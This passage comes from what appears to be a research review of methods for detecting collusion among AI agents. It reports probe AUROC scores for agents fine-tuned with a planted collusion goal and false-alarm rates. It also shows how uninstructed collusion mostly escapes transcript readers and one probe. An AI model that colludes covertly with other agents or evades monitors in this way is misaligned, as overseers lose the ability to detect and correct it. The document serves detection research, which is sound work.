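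In a more demanding test, Mohsin and Rahman gave the model no instruction. They instead fine-tuned it on messages from colluders that had followed their instructions, so that the goal was in its weights. Agents fine-tuned this way voted for the target 96% of the time in a pilot, while agents fine-tuned on honest coordinators' messages never did. The stronger probe separated the two kinds of agent with an AUROC of 0.995, and the free-choice probe with 0.928. The scores were 0.991 and 0.891 on public messages written before any coalition member had publicly argued for the target.

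When the team also left out everything after the first private argument for the target, the stronger probe still scored 0.970. The free-choice probe fell to 0.668, with an uncertainty range that reached chance. The signal thus appeared before the agents had argued for the target even to each other. This supports premise 4 for a planted goal, but coupling doesn't produce a goal that each agent already has in its weights.

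The test covered only ten scenarios, and the probes may have detected some other trace that the colluders' messages left in the weights. At its original threshold, the stronger probe flagged every group with the planted goal, but also 21% of groups fine-tuned on honest messages. The free-choice probe raised no false alarms but flagged only 14% of the planted-goal groups.

Collusion that agents develop without instructions is the most relevant case for the convergence hypothesis, and the evidence on it is mixed. Rose and colleagues report that their detectors transferred only partially to such cases. In one environment, the agents mentioned their coordination in the transcript in just 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so someone reading the text would have missed nearly all of them. Mohsin and Rahman tried their probe on a different collection of uninstructed collusion, in which the agents discussed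 their plans openly. The probe scored 0.50, no better than chance, while a simple word-counting program scored 0.89.
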